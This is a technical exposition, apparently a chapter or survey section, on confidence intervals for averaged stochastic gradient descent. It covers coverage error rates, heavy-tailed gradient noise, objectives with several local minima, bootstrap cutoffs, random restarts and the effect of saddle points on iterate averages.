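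These rates hold only up to unspecified constants, so the coverage error at a given n can be much larger than the rate. In the linear regressions of Chen and colleagues, which used α = 0.501, n^(−(1−α)) is only about 0.003, but intervals with the true V missed the nominal coverage by about seven percentage points. The theorem does not strictly apply to these regressions, because their normally distributed inputs are unbounded.

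### An example with both sources of error

Belomestny and colleagues show that the bound for nonlinear problems cannot be improved. Their example is the strongly convex function

F(x) = x²/2 + (x − sin x)/2,

which has its minimum at 0 and curvature 1 there. Each noisy gradient is the true gradient multiplied by 0 or 2, with equal probability, plus a random +1 or −1. The run starts at the minimum with step sizes ηₖ = ¼(k + 1)^(−α). The gradient variance at the target is 1, so V = 1.

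The bias arises because the curvature, 1 + ½ sin x, is larger just to the right of 0 than just to the left. An iterate that strays to the right returns faster, so the iterates spend more time on the left. To find the size of the effect, expand the gradient near 0 as F′(x) ≈ x + x²/4. Late in the run the iterates barely drift, so the average gradient is close to zero, and the mean of θₖ is about −¼ of the mean of θₖ². The mean of θₖ² is about ηₖ/2, or 1/(8k^α), so the mean of θₖ is about −1/(32k^α). Averaging over the run and multiplying by √n gives a bias of

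−n^(−(α−½)) / (32(1 − α))

limiting standard errors.

The variance of √n θ̄ₙ is approximately 1 + 2n^(−(1−α)), and the excess over 1 comes from two effects of the decreasing steps. After an observation moves the iterate, later steps are smaller and take longer to undo the move, so most observations influence the average slightly more than they would in the limit. This adds 8n^(−(1−α)) to the variance. The last observations have not yet had their full effect on the average when the run ends, which subtracts 6n^(−(1−α)).

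The exponent α determines which error is larger. After a million steps with α = ¾, the bias is 0.004 standard errors, but the variance is 6 to 7% above V, so the interval of plus or minus 1.96 limiting standard errors has about 94.2% coverage. With α = 0.55, the variance is almost exactly V, and the bias is 0.035 standard errors. This bias is small, but it shrinks only as n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many steps.

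Bias affects one-sided intervals more than two-sided ones. In this example the average tends to be too low, so an upper confidence limit falls below the target too often and a lower limit exceeds it too rarely. A two-sided interval loses coverage at one end and gains nearly as much at the other, so its coverage error depends on the square of the bias.

Belomestny and colleagues prove that D in this example is of order n^(−(α−½)) + n^(−(1−α)) for every α between ½ and 1. Earlier work proved this only for α of ¾ or more, where the variance mismatch dominates.

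### From rates to run lengths

Suppose a user knows V and wants one-sided intervals at every confidence level to have a coverage error of at most ε. In the example above, the best exponent is α = ¾, and the run needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps. If the constant is 1, that is 160,000 steps for ε = 0.05 and 100 million for ε = 0.01.

The actual constant here is about 0.27, so the error after 160,000 steps is roughly 0.015. The constant varies between problems. In this example, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The upper bound of order n^(−1/4) ensures that order ε⁻⁴ steps are also enough for an error of ε in every problem that meets the bound's assumptions.

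The requirement grows if the user must estimate V from the path. For example, if the objective is (h/2)θ², with h unknown but between 1 and 1.5, and the gradient noise is normal with variance 1, then V = 1/h². The gradient at step k is hθₖ₋₁ plus noise, so it gives less information about h as the iterates converge to zero, and none at zero.

The information about h is the sum of the mean squares of the iterates, which grows as n^(1−α) rather than n. With step sizes of ¼k^(−2/3), this sum is about 37 after a million steps. The best estimate of h then has a standard error of about 1/√37, or 0.16. When h = 1, the estimated standard error of θ̄ₙ is therefore typically off by about 16%, even though the user knows the target and the noise variance in this family.

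No estimator that uses only the path can have a worst-case relative error below order n^(−(1−α)/2). The sliding-window estimator of Wei and colleagues reaches this rate apart from a logarithmic factor, so no other path-only estimator can improve on its worst-case rate by more than that factor.

For the normal approximation and the estimated variance to both be accurate, D and the relative error of V̂ must each be at most ε. The two errors shrink equally fast when α = ⅔, and both are then of order n^(−1/6). The run therefore needs at least on the order of ε⁻⁶ steps, or 64 million for ε = 0.05, again assuming a constant of 1.

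The scope of this lower bound is narrow:

- It is a worst case over a class that contains the nonlinear example and the quadratic family, with one estimator for the whole class and step sizes of the form above. Any larger class inherits the bound.
- It covers estimators that see only the iterates and the step sizes, as batch means do. The plug-in estimator falls outside it, because a single Hessian would reveal h exactly.
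- It concerns the accuracy of V̂ and not coverage as such. Random scaling and t-intervals from a fixed number of batches do not estimate V consistently in the first place, and the bound does not limit their coverage.

The result also doesn't imply that 64 million steps are enough. Belomestny and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the coverage error of intervals with an estimated V, and this bound contains the square root of the relative error of V̂. Even if V̂ converges at the best possible rate, the bound shrinks no faster than n^(−1/10), reached at α = 0.6, so guaranteeing an error of ε would take order ε⁻¹⁰ steps. The actual error is probably well below the bound, which allows for the worst possible dependence between the estimate and its standard error.

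### When the number of parameters grows with the run

The limit theorem keeps the number of parameters d fixed while n grows. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap* gives an idea of how d enters. If the starting error grows like √d, the bootstrap error is at most of order

d²/√n + d^(3/2)/n^(α−½),

apart from smaller terms and logarithms. The first term alone requires n to be well above d⁴, which is 100 million observations for 100 parameters. The simulations with 200 coefficients and 100,000 observations went much better than this. One reason is that the bound covers every convex region of the parameter space at once, while an interval concerns one coefficient.

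Agrawalla, Balasubramanian and Ghosal (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online Least-Squares SGD When t≳d^{1+δ}*, study least-squares regression when d grows with n and the linear model may be wrong. They consider one fixed combination of the coefficients, such as a single coefficient or a prediction. The last iterate's error in that combination still approaches a normal distribution if n grows at least as fast as d^(1+δ) for some positive δ. Earlier guarantees, for methods that invert the covariance matrix of the inputs, needed n to grow as d^(3/2).

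Their step size is η/(√d k^α), and n has to exceed d because of the factor √d. The steps add up to about ηn^(1−α)/((1 − α)√d), and the starting error becomes negligible only if this sum is large. With d = 10,000 coefficients, inputs with curvature 1 in every direction, η = 1 and α = 0.51, the steps add up to 1.8 after 10,000 observations, and about 16% of the starting error remains in every coefficient. After a million observations they add up to almost 18, and almost none of the starting error remains.

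Agrawalla and colleagues also give an online variance estimate, so a user can compute the interval during the run in time proportional to nd. The theorem covers the last iterate, not the average, so the intervals do not benefit from averaging. The error bound falls slowly as n grows. If the data have finite eighth moments, its main term is (d/n^(2α))^(1/10), which is still 0.39 for d = 100 coefficients and n = 1 million observations, ignoring constants.

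When d exceeds n, ordinary regression does not determine the coefficients, and any interval needs further assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are nonzero and that the inverse covariance matrix of the inputs is sparse. They use a variant of SGD that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, then correct the bias the penalty causes.

With 100 observations, independent inputs and 500 coefficients, of which three were nonzero, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.9% of the time for the nonzero coefficients and 90.8% of the time for the zero coefficients. With 15 nonzero coefficients, coverage fell to 90.5% and 88.4% respectively, and with correlated inputs it was as low as 86.8%.

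### When the gradient noise has infinite variance

The sandwich covariance exists only if S is finite. Suppose the size of the gradient at θ* exceeds a large value r with probability roughly r^(−τ). If the tail index τ is between 1 and 2, the gradient has a finite mean but infinite variance. Rare, very large gradients then dominate every sum, and an estimate of S keeps growing as the run gets longer.

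Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that averaged SGD still converges to θ* for objectives that satisfy a somewhat stronger condition than strong convexity. Its error is of order n^(−(1−1/τ)), up to slowly varying factors, and its limiting distribution is a heavy-tailed stable law. With τ = 1.5 the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many observations. The standard intervals fail here because they assume a √n rate and a normal limit.

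The replacement statistic divides √n(θ̄ₙ − θ*) by the root mean square size of the gradients along the run. The same few large gradients dominate both quantities, so both grow as n^(1/τ−½), and their ratio converges to a fixed distribution without any estimate of τ. Because that distribution is unknown, the user estimates its quantiles by running many short auxiliary SGD runs of length n^r alongside the main one. Each gives one value of the ratio, with the main run's average in place of θ*. The method also works when the variance is finite, so the user doesn't need to know whether it is.

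In linear regressions with a million observations, five coefficients and auxiliary runs of n^0.7 steps, Blanchet and colleagues found 96.8% coverage for noise with τ = 1.5 and 94.4% for normal noise. The intervals were about 50 times as long for the τ = 1.5 noise. With 20 coefficients, coverage was about 98% for both kinds of noise, so the intervals were longer than necessary.

Coverage depends heavily on the length of the auxiliary runs. There are 63 runs of length n^0.7 but only 15 of length n^0.8. With 15 runs, the estimated 95% quantile is the largest of the 15 values, and coverage with five coefficients and normal noise fell to 86.4%.

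They also tested the method on real images. They trained a neural network on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression with 448 coefficients to its output. The target was the solution that a classical optimiser found on the same data. Over 500 runs, coverage averaged 92.1% with random scaling and 95.5% with the new method. Coverage was within simulation error of 95% for only 21% of the individual coefficients with random scaling, compared with 93% with the new method.

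This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Blanchet and colleagues chose the exponent 0.7 after computing the coverage for several exponents in the same experiment, which a user with one data set and one run cannot do. Gradients from a stored data set have finite variance, because they take only finitely many values at any given parameter value. "Infinite variance" is therefore an approximation to how they behave over a run of realistic length.

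## Several local minima and the question of which parameter is being estimated

Every coverage figure so far is for a single target θ*, which is unique because the limit theorem assumes strong convexity. When the objective has several local minima, runs of the same algorithm on data from the same population can converge to different values.

A mixture of two normal distributions is a simple example. Suppose that each observation y comes from N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1) with equal probability. The user knows everything about this population except the centres, and so fits the model ½N(θ, 1) + ½N(−θ, 1). With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the SGD update is

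θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − ηₖ(θₖ₋₁ − yₖ tanh(yₖθₖ₋₁)).

Because tanh rises from −1 to 1, y tanh(yθ) is almost exactly |y| when θ is well above zero, so the run estimates the mean of |y|, which is very nearly 3. When θ is well below zero, the run estimates −3. F has minima at 3 and −3 and a local maximum at 0. Reversing the sign of the starting value reverses the sign of every later iterate, so if users choose starting points symmetrically around zero, exactly half of all runs end near each minimum.

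The mean over runs is then 0, and the standard deviation over runs is about √(9 + 1/n), because V is very nearly 1 at both minima. The standard deviation is 3.002 after 100 observations and 3.000 after a million. More data make each run more accurate, but the spread between runs stays close to 3.

Methods that pool independent runs therefore fail here. If four of six parallel runs end at 3 and two end at −3, the average is 1 and the t-interval is 1 ± 3.25, which contains 3 but not −3. Over all possible splits, the interval contains 3 about 66% of the time and −3 equally often. It contains 0 about 97% of the time, although 0 is the worst fit between the two minima. With 100 runs, the interval is about ±0.6 around a value near 0 and contains neither minimum.

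A single run can also include iterates near both minima. If the first 100 of 10,000 iterates lie near −3 and the rest near 3, the early iterates shift the average by 100 × 6/10,000 = 0.06, or six standard errors. If the run stays near 3, the shift relative to the standard error falls as 1/√n, so it reaches a tenth of a standard error only after 36 million steps. Discarding the early iterates removes the shift, but the user has to notice the jump first.

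### A limit theorem for each minimum

The usual repair is to prove a limit theorem for the runs that converge to one particular minimum. Pelletier (1998), in *Weak convergence rates for stochastic approximation with application to multiple targets*, studied convergence rates in this setting, and Fort proved limit theorems for both single iterates and averages. Zhong and colleagues restate the result for averaged SGD under slightly weaker conditions on the noise. For a local minimum θ* that the run reaches with positive probability, it says that, given θₖ → θ*,

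√n (θ̄ₙ − θ*) → N(0, A⁻¹SA⁻¹) in distribution,

where A and S are the Hessian and the gradient noise covariance at that minimum.

The conditions concern only the neighbourhood of θ*. The gradient must be smooth there, the Hessian at θ* must be positive definite, and the gradient noise must have bounded moments while the iterates are close. The step sizes are the usual ηk^(−α) with α between ½ and 1. Conditioning on convergence replaces two of the four premises that strong convexity supplied, that there is a single target and that the gradient pulls the iterates towards it from everywhere.

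The theorem does not establish whether a run converges to a minimum, a question Fort explicitly leaves to other work. For the symmetric mixture, Zhong and colleagues prove that SGD converges to one of the two minima with probability 1 if the components are far enough apart. In such a case the result has a simpler form, in which the average has a normal error around the limit of its own run. The target parameter is then a random variable that depends on the starting point and the data.

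The covariance generally differs between minima. The function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has a local minimum near 0.96 with curvature 7.1 and a lower one near −1.04 with curvature 8.9. If the gradient noise has variance 1 at both, the standard error after 10,000 observations is 0.0014 at the first minimum and 0.0011 at the second.

The difference matters more for a user who reports the last iterate with step sizes η/k, because η must suit the curvature at every minimum the run might reach. Averaging the iterates with α below 1 removes this requirement.

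### Why conditioning breaks the standard proof

The proof for strongly convex objectives relies on the noise term ξₖ having mean zero given everything that happened before step k. This is no longer true among runs that end at a particular minimum, because ξₖ affects where a run ends.

Suppose that a run in the mixture problem is near 0, and that the next noise term is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After +1 the run ends at 3 with probability 0.8, and after −1 with probability 0.2. Among the runs that end at 3, the noise term was +1 in

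(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

of cases, so its mean is 0.6 instead of 0. Conditioning on the destination selects for noise that pushed the run towards it. The terms are then no longer a martingale difference sequence, and the martingale central limit theorem does not apply to them. Fort points out that, for this reason, the problem with several targets is not a special case of the problem with one.

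Fort's way around this is to replace the destination with something that is already known at each step. In the mixture problem, let Bₖ be the event that iterate k lies within 1 of the minimum at 3. Define

ζₖ₊₁ = ξₖ₊₁ if Bₖ occurs, and 0 otherwise.

Whether Bₖ occurs depends only on the first k steps. Given those steps, ζₖ₊₁ is either ξₖ₊₁ or zero, and its mean is zero in both cases. The ζ terms are therefore a martingale difference sequence without any conditioning.

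If a run converges to 3, Bₖ occurs at every step from some point on, so the sums of ζ and ξ differ in only finitely many terms and their difference divided by √n tends to zero. If a run converges to −3, Bₖ eventually stops occurring, so the sum of ζ stops changing and, divided by √n, also tends to zero. A version of the martingale central limit theorem that lets the limiting variance differ between runs then gives a normal limit with variance S for the runs that converge to 3 and a limit of zero for the others. Multiplying by A⁻¹ as before completes the proof.

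Fort shows that suitable events exist for any target, so the argument does not depend on the layout of this example. The theorem also allows the limiting noise covariance to be random, in which case the limit is a mixture of normal distributions.

### Bootstrap copies that end at another minimum

The conditional theorem gives an interval only if the user can estimate A⁻¹SA⁻¹ at the minimum that the run reached. Zhong and colleagues estimate it with the multiplier bootstrap, which starts randomly reweighted copies of the main run from the same point.

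With several minima, a copy can end in a different basin from the main run, and a single such copy can make the variance estimate far too large. In the mixture problem with n = 10,000, the true standard error is 0.01. If one copy out of 500 ends at −3 while the main run ends at 3, its squared deviation is 36. That adds 36/500 = 0.072 to the estimated variance and raises the estimated standard error to 0.27.

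Zhong and colleagues therefore discard every copy whose last iterate is farther than a cutoff r₀ from the main run's last iterate. They then form the interval as usual, from the covariance or the quantiles of the remaining copies.

The quantile interval would change little if a few stray copies remained, because one copy in 500 hardly moves a 2.5% quantile. Its proof also needs weaker assumptions, namely conditions near the minimum and a positive probability that the copies converge to the same minimum as the main run. The proof for the covariance version needs conditions on the whole parameter space. Every local minimum must have at least a fixed amount of curvature, the gradient noise must have light tails and act in every direction, and F must have four continuous derivatives. The step-size exponent must also stay below a limit that depends on the saddle points.

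As the run length grows, the probability that each of the two intervals contains the minimum the run converges to approaches the nominal level. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* lists this analysis among those that do not bound the coverage error at a given run length, so evidence about finite runs has to come from simulation.

### Coverage in the mixture model

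Zhong and colleagues tested both procedures on the symmetric mixture with 5 and 25 parameters. Each observation came from a normal distribution with unit variance in every direction, centred at θ* or −θ* with equal probability. They set θ* = (s, 0, …, 0), where s is the signal strength. Each run started at a random point in a cube of side 10 centred at the origin and used five observations per step, with α = 47/92, or about 0.51. They added a small random disturbance to each step because the gradient at the origin is zero on every observation, so a run that landed there would otherwise never move.

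They used 500 bootstrap copies, with weights drawn uniformly from the interval from 1 − √3 to 1 + √3. They repeated each experiment 5,000 times, so the simulation error of a coverage near 95% is about 0.3 percentage points. The table gives the coverage, in per cent, of nominal 95% intervals for the first coordinate.

| Signal strength s | 5 parameters: quantiles | 5: covariance | 5: true V | 25 parameters: quantiles | 25: covariance | 25: true V |
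|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 47.4 |
| 1.5 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 |
| 2.0 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 89.1 |
| 2.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 91.1 |
| 3.0 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.4 |

Coverage here must mean how often the interval contains the minimum that the run approached. The starting points are symmetric around the origin, so about half of the runs end near −θ*, and the intervals could not have contained θ* in much more than half of the runs.

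The intervals from the estimated covariance are accurate from a signal of s = 1.5 upwards with 5 parameters, and from about 2.5 with 25 parameters. Bootstrap coverage with exponential weights was within about one percentage point of coverage with uniform weights, even though the uniform weights are negative about a fifth of the time, and a bootstrap copy then steps uphill.

The intervals that use the true V do worst with 25 parameters and a weak signal. If the average's errors are normal and centred on the target, 47% coverage at s = 1 implies a standard deviation about three times what the limit theorem predicts. The random starts and the weak signal probably both contribute. A random start in the cube is typically about 14 units from the origin with 25 parameters, compared with about 6 with 5 parameters, so the early iterates are farther from either minimum. A weak signal reduces the curvature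 at the minima and flattens the region between them, so a run takes longer to settle.

The bootstrap intervals partly make up for this because the copies go through the same slow start as the main run. At s = 1 with 25 parameters, the covariance intervals were almost twice as long as those based on the true V, and their coverage was 87%, compared with 47%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a logistic regression with ten coefficients and a nonconvex penalty that shrinks small coefficients more than large ones. They drew batches of five from a fixed set of 1,000 records for 8,000 steps. The bootstrap intervals contained the first coefficient of the minimiser between 93.5% and 95.7% of the time with independent inputs, and between 90.3% and 93.7% of the time with correlated inputs. Intervals that used the true V contained it about 90% of the time with independent inputs and 82 to 86% of the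 time with correlated inputs. The runs started close to the minimiser, so this is a weaker test of how the method handles several minima. The target was the minimiser for the 1,000 stored records, so the results don't measure how often the intervals contain the corresponding coefficient for the population the records came from.

### Whether an interval for one of several minima is useful

A user who fits a model usually wants the best-fitting parameters, so an interval for whichever minimum the run reached may seem of little use. Two analysts whose runs reached different minima could report 95% intervals that do not overlap, and both would be valid under the conditional theorem. Neither interval would show that the other minimum exists.

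The problem is most obvious when someone compares two fits. Suppose two laboratories each fit the symmetric mixture to 10,000 observations from the same population, and one run ends at 3 and the other at −3. The estimates differ by 6, with a standard error of 0.014, so a routine test would overwhelmingly reject the hypothesis that the two populations are the same. Yen-Chi Chen (2018), in *Statistical Inference with Local Optima*, recommends pooling both samples, fitting the pooled data from several random starts and keeping the best optimum. The fit to each sample then starts from that point, so that both fits approach the same optimum if the populations are the same.

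The objection does not apply when the user can show that only one minimum exists, as in the logistic regression with the nonconvex penalty. The penalty on a coefficient t is λt²/(1 + t²), and its second derivative is never below −λ/2. The logistic loss is strictly convex unless some input is an exact linear combination of the others. When λ is small, all points with zero gradient lie in a bounded region around the origin, and the curvature of the logistic loss there exceeds λ/2 in every direction. The objective is not convex everywhere, but it is strictly convex in that region and so has only one minimum, which the conditional theorem covers.

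In other problems, several minima describe the same model. The symmetric mixtures with θ = 3 and θ = −3 assign the same probability to every set of observations, so no data can distinguish between them. A mixture with five interchangeable components has 5! = 120 equivalent minima, one for each way of numbering the components. Statisticians call moving between these minima label switching. Quantities that do not depend on the numbering, such as |θ| and the predicted density of a new observation in the symmetric mixture, have the same value at all equivalent minima.

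A user can also choose one of the equivalent minima as the target, for example by flipping the sign of every run that ends below zero. The six parallel runs then all estimate 3, and their t-interval is valid again. Such rules need care when there are several parameters. If the rule makes the first coordinate positive, but that coordinate has a true value of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.02, which runs are flipped depends largely on sampling noise.

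For bootstrap intervals from stored data, Yen-Chi Chen recommends starting the fit to every bootstrap sample at the original estimate. The objective for the resampled data is close to the original one, so it has an optimum near the estimate, and the estimate usually lies in that optimum's basin. All the fits then approach the same optimum, and label switching rarely occurs. Zhong and colleagues cannot do this because their copies run alongside the main run, before its final estimate exists, so they need the cutoff.

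The conditional theorem is also enough for questions that have the same answer at every minimum. For example, an unequal mixture of two normal distributions in the plane might have its best fit at (3, 0) and a worse local optimum at (−3, 0). An interval for the first coordinate depends on where the run ended, but the second coordinate is zero at both optima. A 5% test of whether the second coordinate is zero gives a false alarm in about 5% of the runs that end at each optimum, and therefore in about 5% of all runs, however likely a run is to end at each one.

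The user has to know in advance that the test has the same answer at every minimum, which usually requires an argument about the model. Here, the second coordinate of an observation is pure noise, independent of the first. By Stein's identity for normal variables, the gradient of F in the second coordinate is then θ₂ multiplied by a positive number at every θ, so θ₂ = 0 wherever the gradient is zero. In most models there is no such argument, and the test may have a different answer at each minimum.

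Symmetry is likely to be the main complication in problems such as phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from measurements that lose its sign. Agrawalla and colleagues call phase retrieval and matrix sensing "relatively tamer" nonconvex problems, and list as future work confidence intervals for them when the number of parameters grows with the data.

### Covering the best minimum

If a user does want the global optimum, the natural remedy is to start from several random points and keep the best result. Yen-Chi Chen derives how this affects coverage for estimates that come from gradient ascent on the full likelihood. Let q be the probability that one random start falls in the basin of the global optimum, and let M be the number of starts. The chance that every start misses the basin is (1 − q)^M, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for the global optimum is, for large samples, at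 least

0.95 − (1 − q)^M.

With q = 0.5, ten starts bring coverage to 94.9%. With q = 0.1, ten starts give 60% and fifty give 94.5%. With q = 0.01, even 300 starts give only 90%. The user does not know q, and no sample size compensates for too few starts.

Yen-Chi Chen also describes what the interval covers when M is too small. Suppose that one start reaches the best local optimum with probability 0.1 and the second best with probability 0.3. After ten starts, the probability of missing both is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. An interval from the best of the ten fits then contains the value at one of the top two optima at close to its nominal rate, although the user does not learn which one. To guarantee 95% coverage in total, Chen suggests splitting the permitted error, for example by building a 97.5% interval and allowing a 2.5% chance that all starts miss the chosen set of optima.

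A likelihood-ratio confidence region consists of all parameter values whose log-likelihood is at most a fixed amount below that of the estimate. It contains the global optimum at least at the nominal rate, whatever the number of starts. If the estimate is only a local optimum, the threshold is lower, so the region includes every value it would have included if the user had found the global optimum.

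The drawback is that the user cannot compute this region. Suppose that (x² − 1)² + 0.3x is the average negative log-likelihood, the sample is large and the run ended at the worse minimum near 0.96. The region is then a very short interval around 0.96 together with everything from about −1.36 to −0.56, where the likelihood is higher. The user doesn't know about the second part, or they would have moved there. The standard interval contains only points near 0.96. Inverting the score test, which keeps the parameter values where the average gradient is near zero, also gives a valid region, but that region contains a piece around every local optimum and every saddle point.

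With SGD, restarts have a further cost, because SGD never computes the objective and so cannot tell which run ended lowest. Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen (2019), in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*, analyse a procedure that runs SGD from K random starts and compares the results on m additional observations. They bound the probability that the selected run's objective is more than ε above the global minimum by

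cK/(ε²m) + [κ + c(1/(ε²n^α) + n^(1−α)/√b)]^K,

where n is the number of steps, b is the number of observations per step and c is a constant. The number κ, which is below 1, combines the probability of starting outside the basin with part of the probability that a run leaves it after starting inside.

The second term shrinks geometrically with K, as in Yen-Chi Chen's formula. The first grows in proportion to K, because each extra run is another chance for a poor fit to look good on the m observations. The comparison also needs many observations if the minima are almost equally good. If two minima differ by 0.01 in expected loss, and the difference in their losses on one observation has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 38,000 observations for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors.

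Fehrman and colleagues use large batches to make it unlikely that a few large noise terms carry a run out of a basin. Their bound contains the term n^(1−α)/√b, which grows with the number of steps n unless the batch size b grows too. With α = ¾ and 10,000 steps, n^(1−α) is 10, so b must be well above 100 for the term to be small. The large batches are a sufficient condition in their proof, and small batches worked well in the mixture experiments. Their result concerns the value of the objective and the distance to the set of global minima, which may form a continuous family, so it does not by itself give a confidence interval for a parameter.

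### What the intervals leave out

Standard errors from a single run describe how the estimate varies around one minimum, which is only one of the five sources of uncertainty that Yen-Chi Chen lists. The other four do not affect the length of a confidence interval built from these standard errors. They are the number of starts, the difference between the data-driven distribution of starting points and its large-sample version, the movement of the basin boundaries from sample to sample, and the difference between the algorithm's discrete steps and the continuous path that the theory assumes.

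The probability of each basin is missing for the same reason. The share of discarded bootstrap copies does not estimate it, because all copies begin at the main run's starting point and use its data. The share measures only how often reweighting the observations would have changed the basin where the run ends. A new start or a new data set could change it far more often. In the symmetric mixture, almost every copy of a run started at θ = 5 will end at 3, but a run started at random will end at −3 half the time.

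The intervals also don't measure how good the minimum is. For (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, the interval at the worse minimum is only slightly longer than the interval at the better one, and in other problems it could be shorter. A narrow interval means strong curvature or little gradient noise where the run stopped, and neither implies a low loss.

The user chooses the cutoff r₀. In the theory, it is about 0.38 times the radius around each minimum within which the curvature stays above half of its guaranteed lower bound. A user doesn't know this radius, and in practice Zhong and colleagues ask only for a "reasonably small" constant. In the one-dimensional mixture, with η = 1, α = ¾ and 10,000 steps, copies in the same basin as the main run have last iterates about 0.02 from its last iterate, and the other minimum is 6 away, so any cutoff between about 0.1 and 5 gives the same result. The choice is harder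 when minima lie close together. The distance between copies in the same basin also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a cutoff that works for a one-parameter model may discard valid copies in a model with thousands.

Finally, the guarantee is conditional on the run converging to the minimum, which no finite run can confirm. A run that has stayed near 3 for 10,000 steps could still cross to −3. However, if every run converges to some minimum, the probability that a run is near 3 at step n or converges to 3, but not both, tends to zero as n grows. The interval therefore has the same limiting coverage given only that the last iterate lies near the minimum, which the user could check if the location of the minimum were known. This argument gives no bound on how long a run has to be before the runs near 3 and the runs that converge to 3 are nearly the same.

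Recent work on other problems also assumes that the run has come close to a solution. *Online Covariance Estimation in Nonsmooth Stochastic Approximation* (2025) estimates the covariance for objectives that may be neither convex nor smooth, using only the path of the iterates. Near the solution, many nonsmooth objectives are smooth along a particular surface, and the proof uses the projection of each iterate onto that surface. This works only while the iterates stay near the solution, so the proof first covers the run up to the moment it leaves that neighbourhood, and then removes this restriction. The estimator converges at the same rate as in the smooth case.

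*Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (2026) likewise assumes that the run gets close to a minimum, and shows that SGD then converges as fast as it does on a strongly convex quadratic. In this setting the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum, so S is zero there and the limit theorem gives no spread to estimate. *Online Covariance Estimation for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) extends covariance estimation to parameters that lie in a curved space, and reviews similar extensions to problems with constraints.

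Another approach is to estimate a long-run average instead of the parameters at a minimum. With a constant step size, a run does not settle at one minimum, but under suitable conditions its iterates have the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Zhu, Lou and colleagues used their six parallel runs to build confidence intervals for the average of a chosen function of the iterates under this distribution. That average need not equal the function's value at any minimum. In a nonconvex problem with a constant step size, the intervals reached their nominal coverage early in the run.

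## Saddle points and the time spent near them

The conditional limit theorem applies to runs that converge to a minimum, but it does not cover how long they take to get there. On a strongly convex objective, a small step against the average gradient always brings the parameters closer to the target, but near a saddle point it may not. In the symmetric mixture with two parameters and best fits at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the average gradient has no horizontal component anywhere on the vertical axis. Gradient descent without noise that starts at (0, 5) therefore converges to the saddle at the origin. SGD can leave the saddle because its gradients are noisy, but leaving takes time, and the average includes the iterates from that time.

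### How noise starts the escape

Let x be the position of a run relative to a strict saddle, along a direction with curvature −0.5. If the step size is 0.01 and the gradient noise has variance 1, the update near the saddle is

xₖ = 1.005 xₖ₋₁ + 0.01 ξₖ,

where ξₖ has mean 0 and variance 1. A run that starts exactly at the saddle has x = 0, so the gradient contributes nothing and only the noise moves it, by about 0.01. From then on, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.005 and adds more noise. The variance vₖ of xₖ follows vₖ = 1.005²vₖ₋₁ + 0.0001, which gives

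vₖ ≈ 0.01 (1.005²ᵏ − 1).

The typical distance from the saddle soon becomes about 0.1 × 1.005ᵏ, and it reaches 1 after about 460 steps. The noise has the same effect as starting 0.1 away from the saddle. Without noise, a run that starts 0.001 away needs almost 1,400 steps to reach 1.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, gives the general formula. For downward curvature γ, step size η and noise standard deviation σ, the time to reach distance r is approximately

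(1/(ηγ)) log(r/ε),

where ε is the larger of the starting displacement and σ√(η/(2γ)). With half the step size, the example takes about 1,060 steps, more than twice as long, because a smaller step also weakens the initial push. With the original step size and a downward curvature of 0.05, it takes about 2,400.

These figures describe a typical distance, and individual runs differ widely. In the original example, half the runs need more than about 540 steps to get 1 unit away, and one in 20 needs more than about 1,000. Runs are slow when the early noise terms nearly cancel.

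When step sizes decrease, a run takes longer to leave a saddle that it reaches later. Suppose a run with η = 1 and α = ¾ reaches the same saddle at step 10,000, when its step size is 0.001. It then needs about 9,000 more steps to get 1 unit away.

### The effect on the average

Suppose a run of 100,000 steps spends its first 2,000 near a saddle 3 units from the minimum where the run ends. Those steps shift the average of the iterates by 2,000 × 3/100,000 = 0.06. If the sandwich covariance at the minimum is 1, the standard error is 0.0032, so the shift is 19 standard errors.

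The consequence for the interval depends on the method:

| Method | Half-length of the 95% interval | Half-length without the saddle | Contains the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.006 | 0.006 | No |
| Ten equal batches | 0.14 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Random scaling | 0.23 | 0.008 | Yes |

Only 2% of the terms that the plug-in estimator averages come from the time near the saddle, so its interval has the usual length but the wrong centre. The other two methods use the path of the iterates, which contains a large jump. Their intervals still contain the minimum but are 20 to 30 times too long to be useful. The user can at least tell from the length that something happened during the run.

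As with an early jump between basins, the shift shrinks to zero relative to the standard error as the number of steps grows. The conditional limit theorem in Zhong and colleagues therefore holds for the average of all iterates, with none discarded. In this example, however, the shift falls to one standard error only after 36 million steps, and to a tenth of a standard error after 3.6 billion.

### How many iterates to discard

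Discarding the first 2,000 iterates would remove the shift and lengthen the interval by only 1%. Discarding only 1,900 would leave 100 iterates near the saddle, which would still move the average by about one standard error and reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 84%.

No general rule gives the right number, because the escape time depends on chance and on the curvature and noise at the saddle, both unknown to the user. A run may also pass near several saddles.

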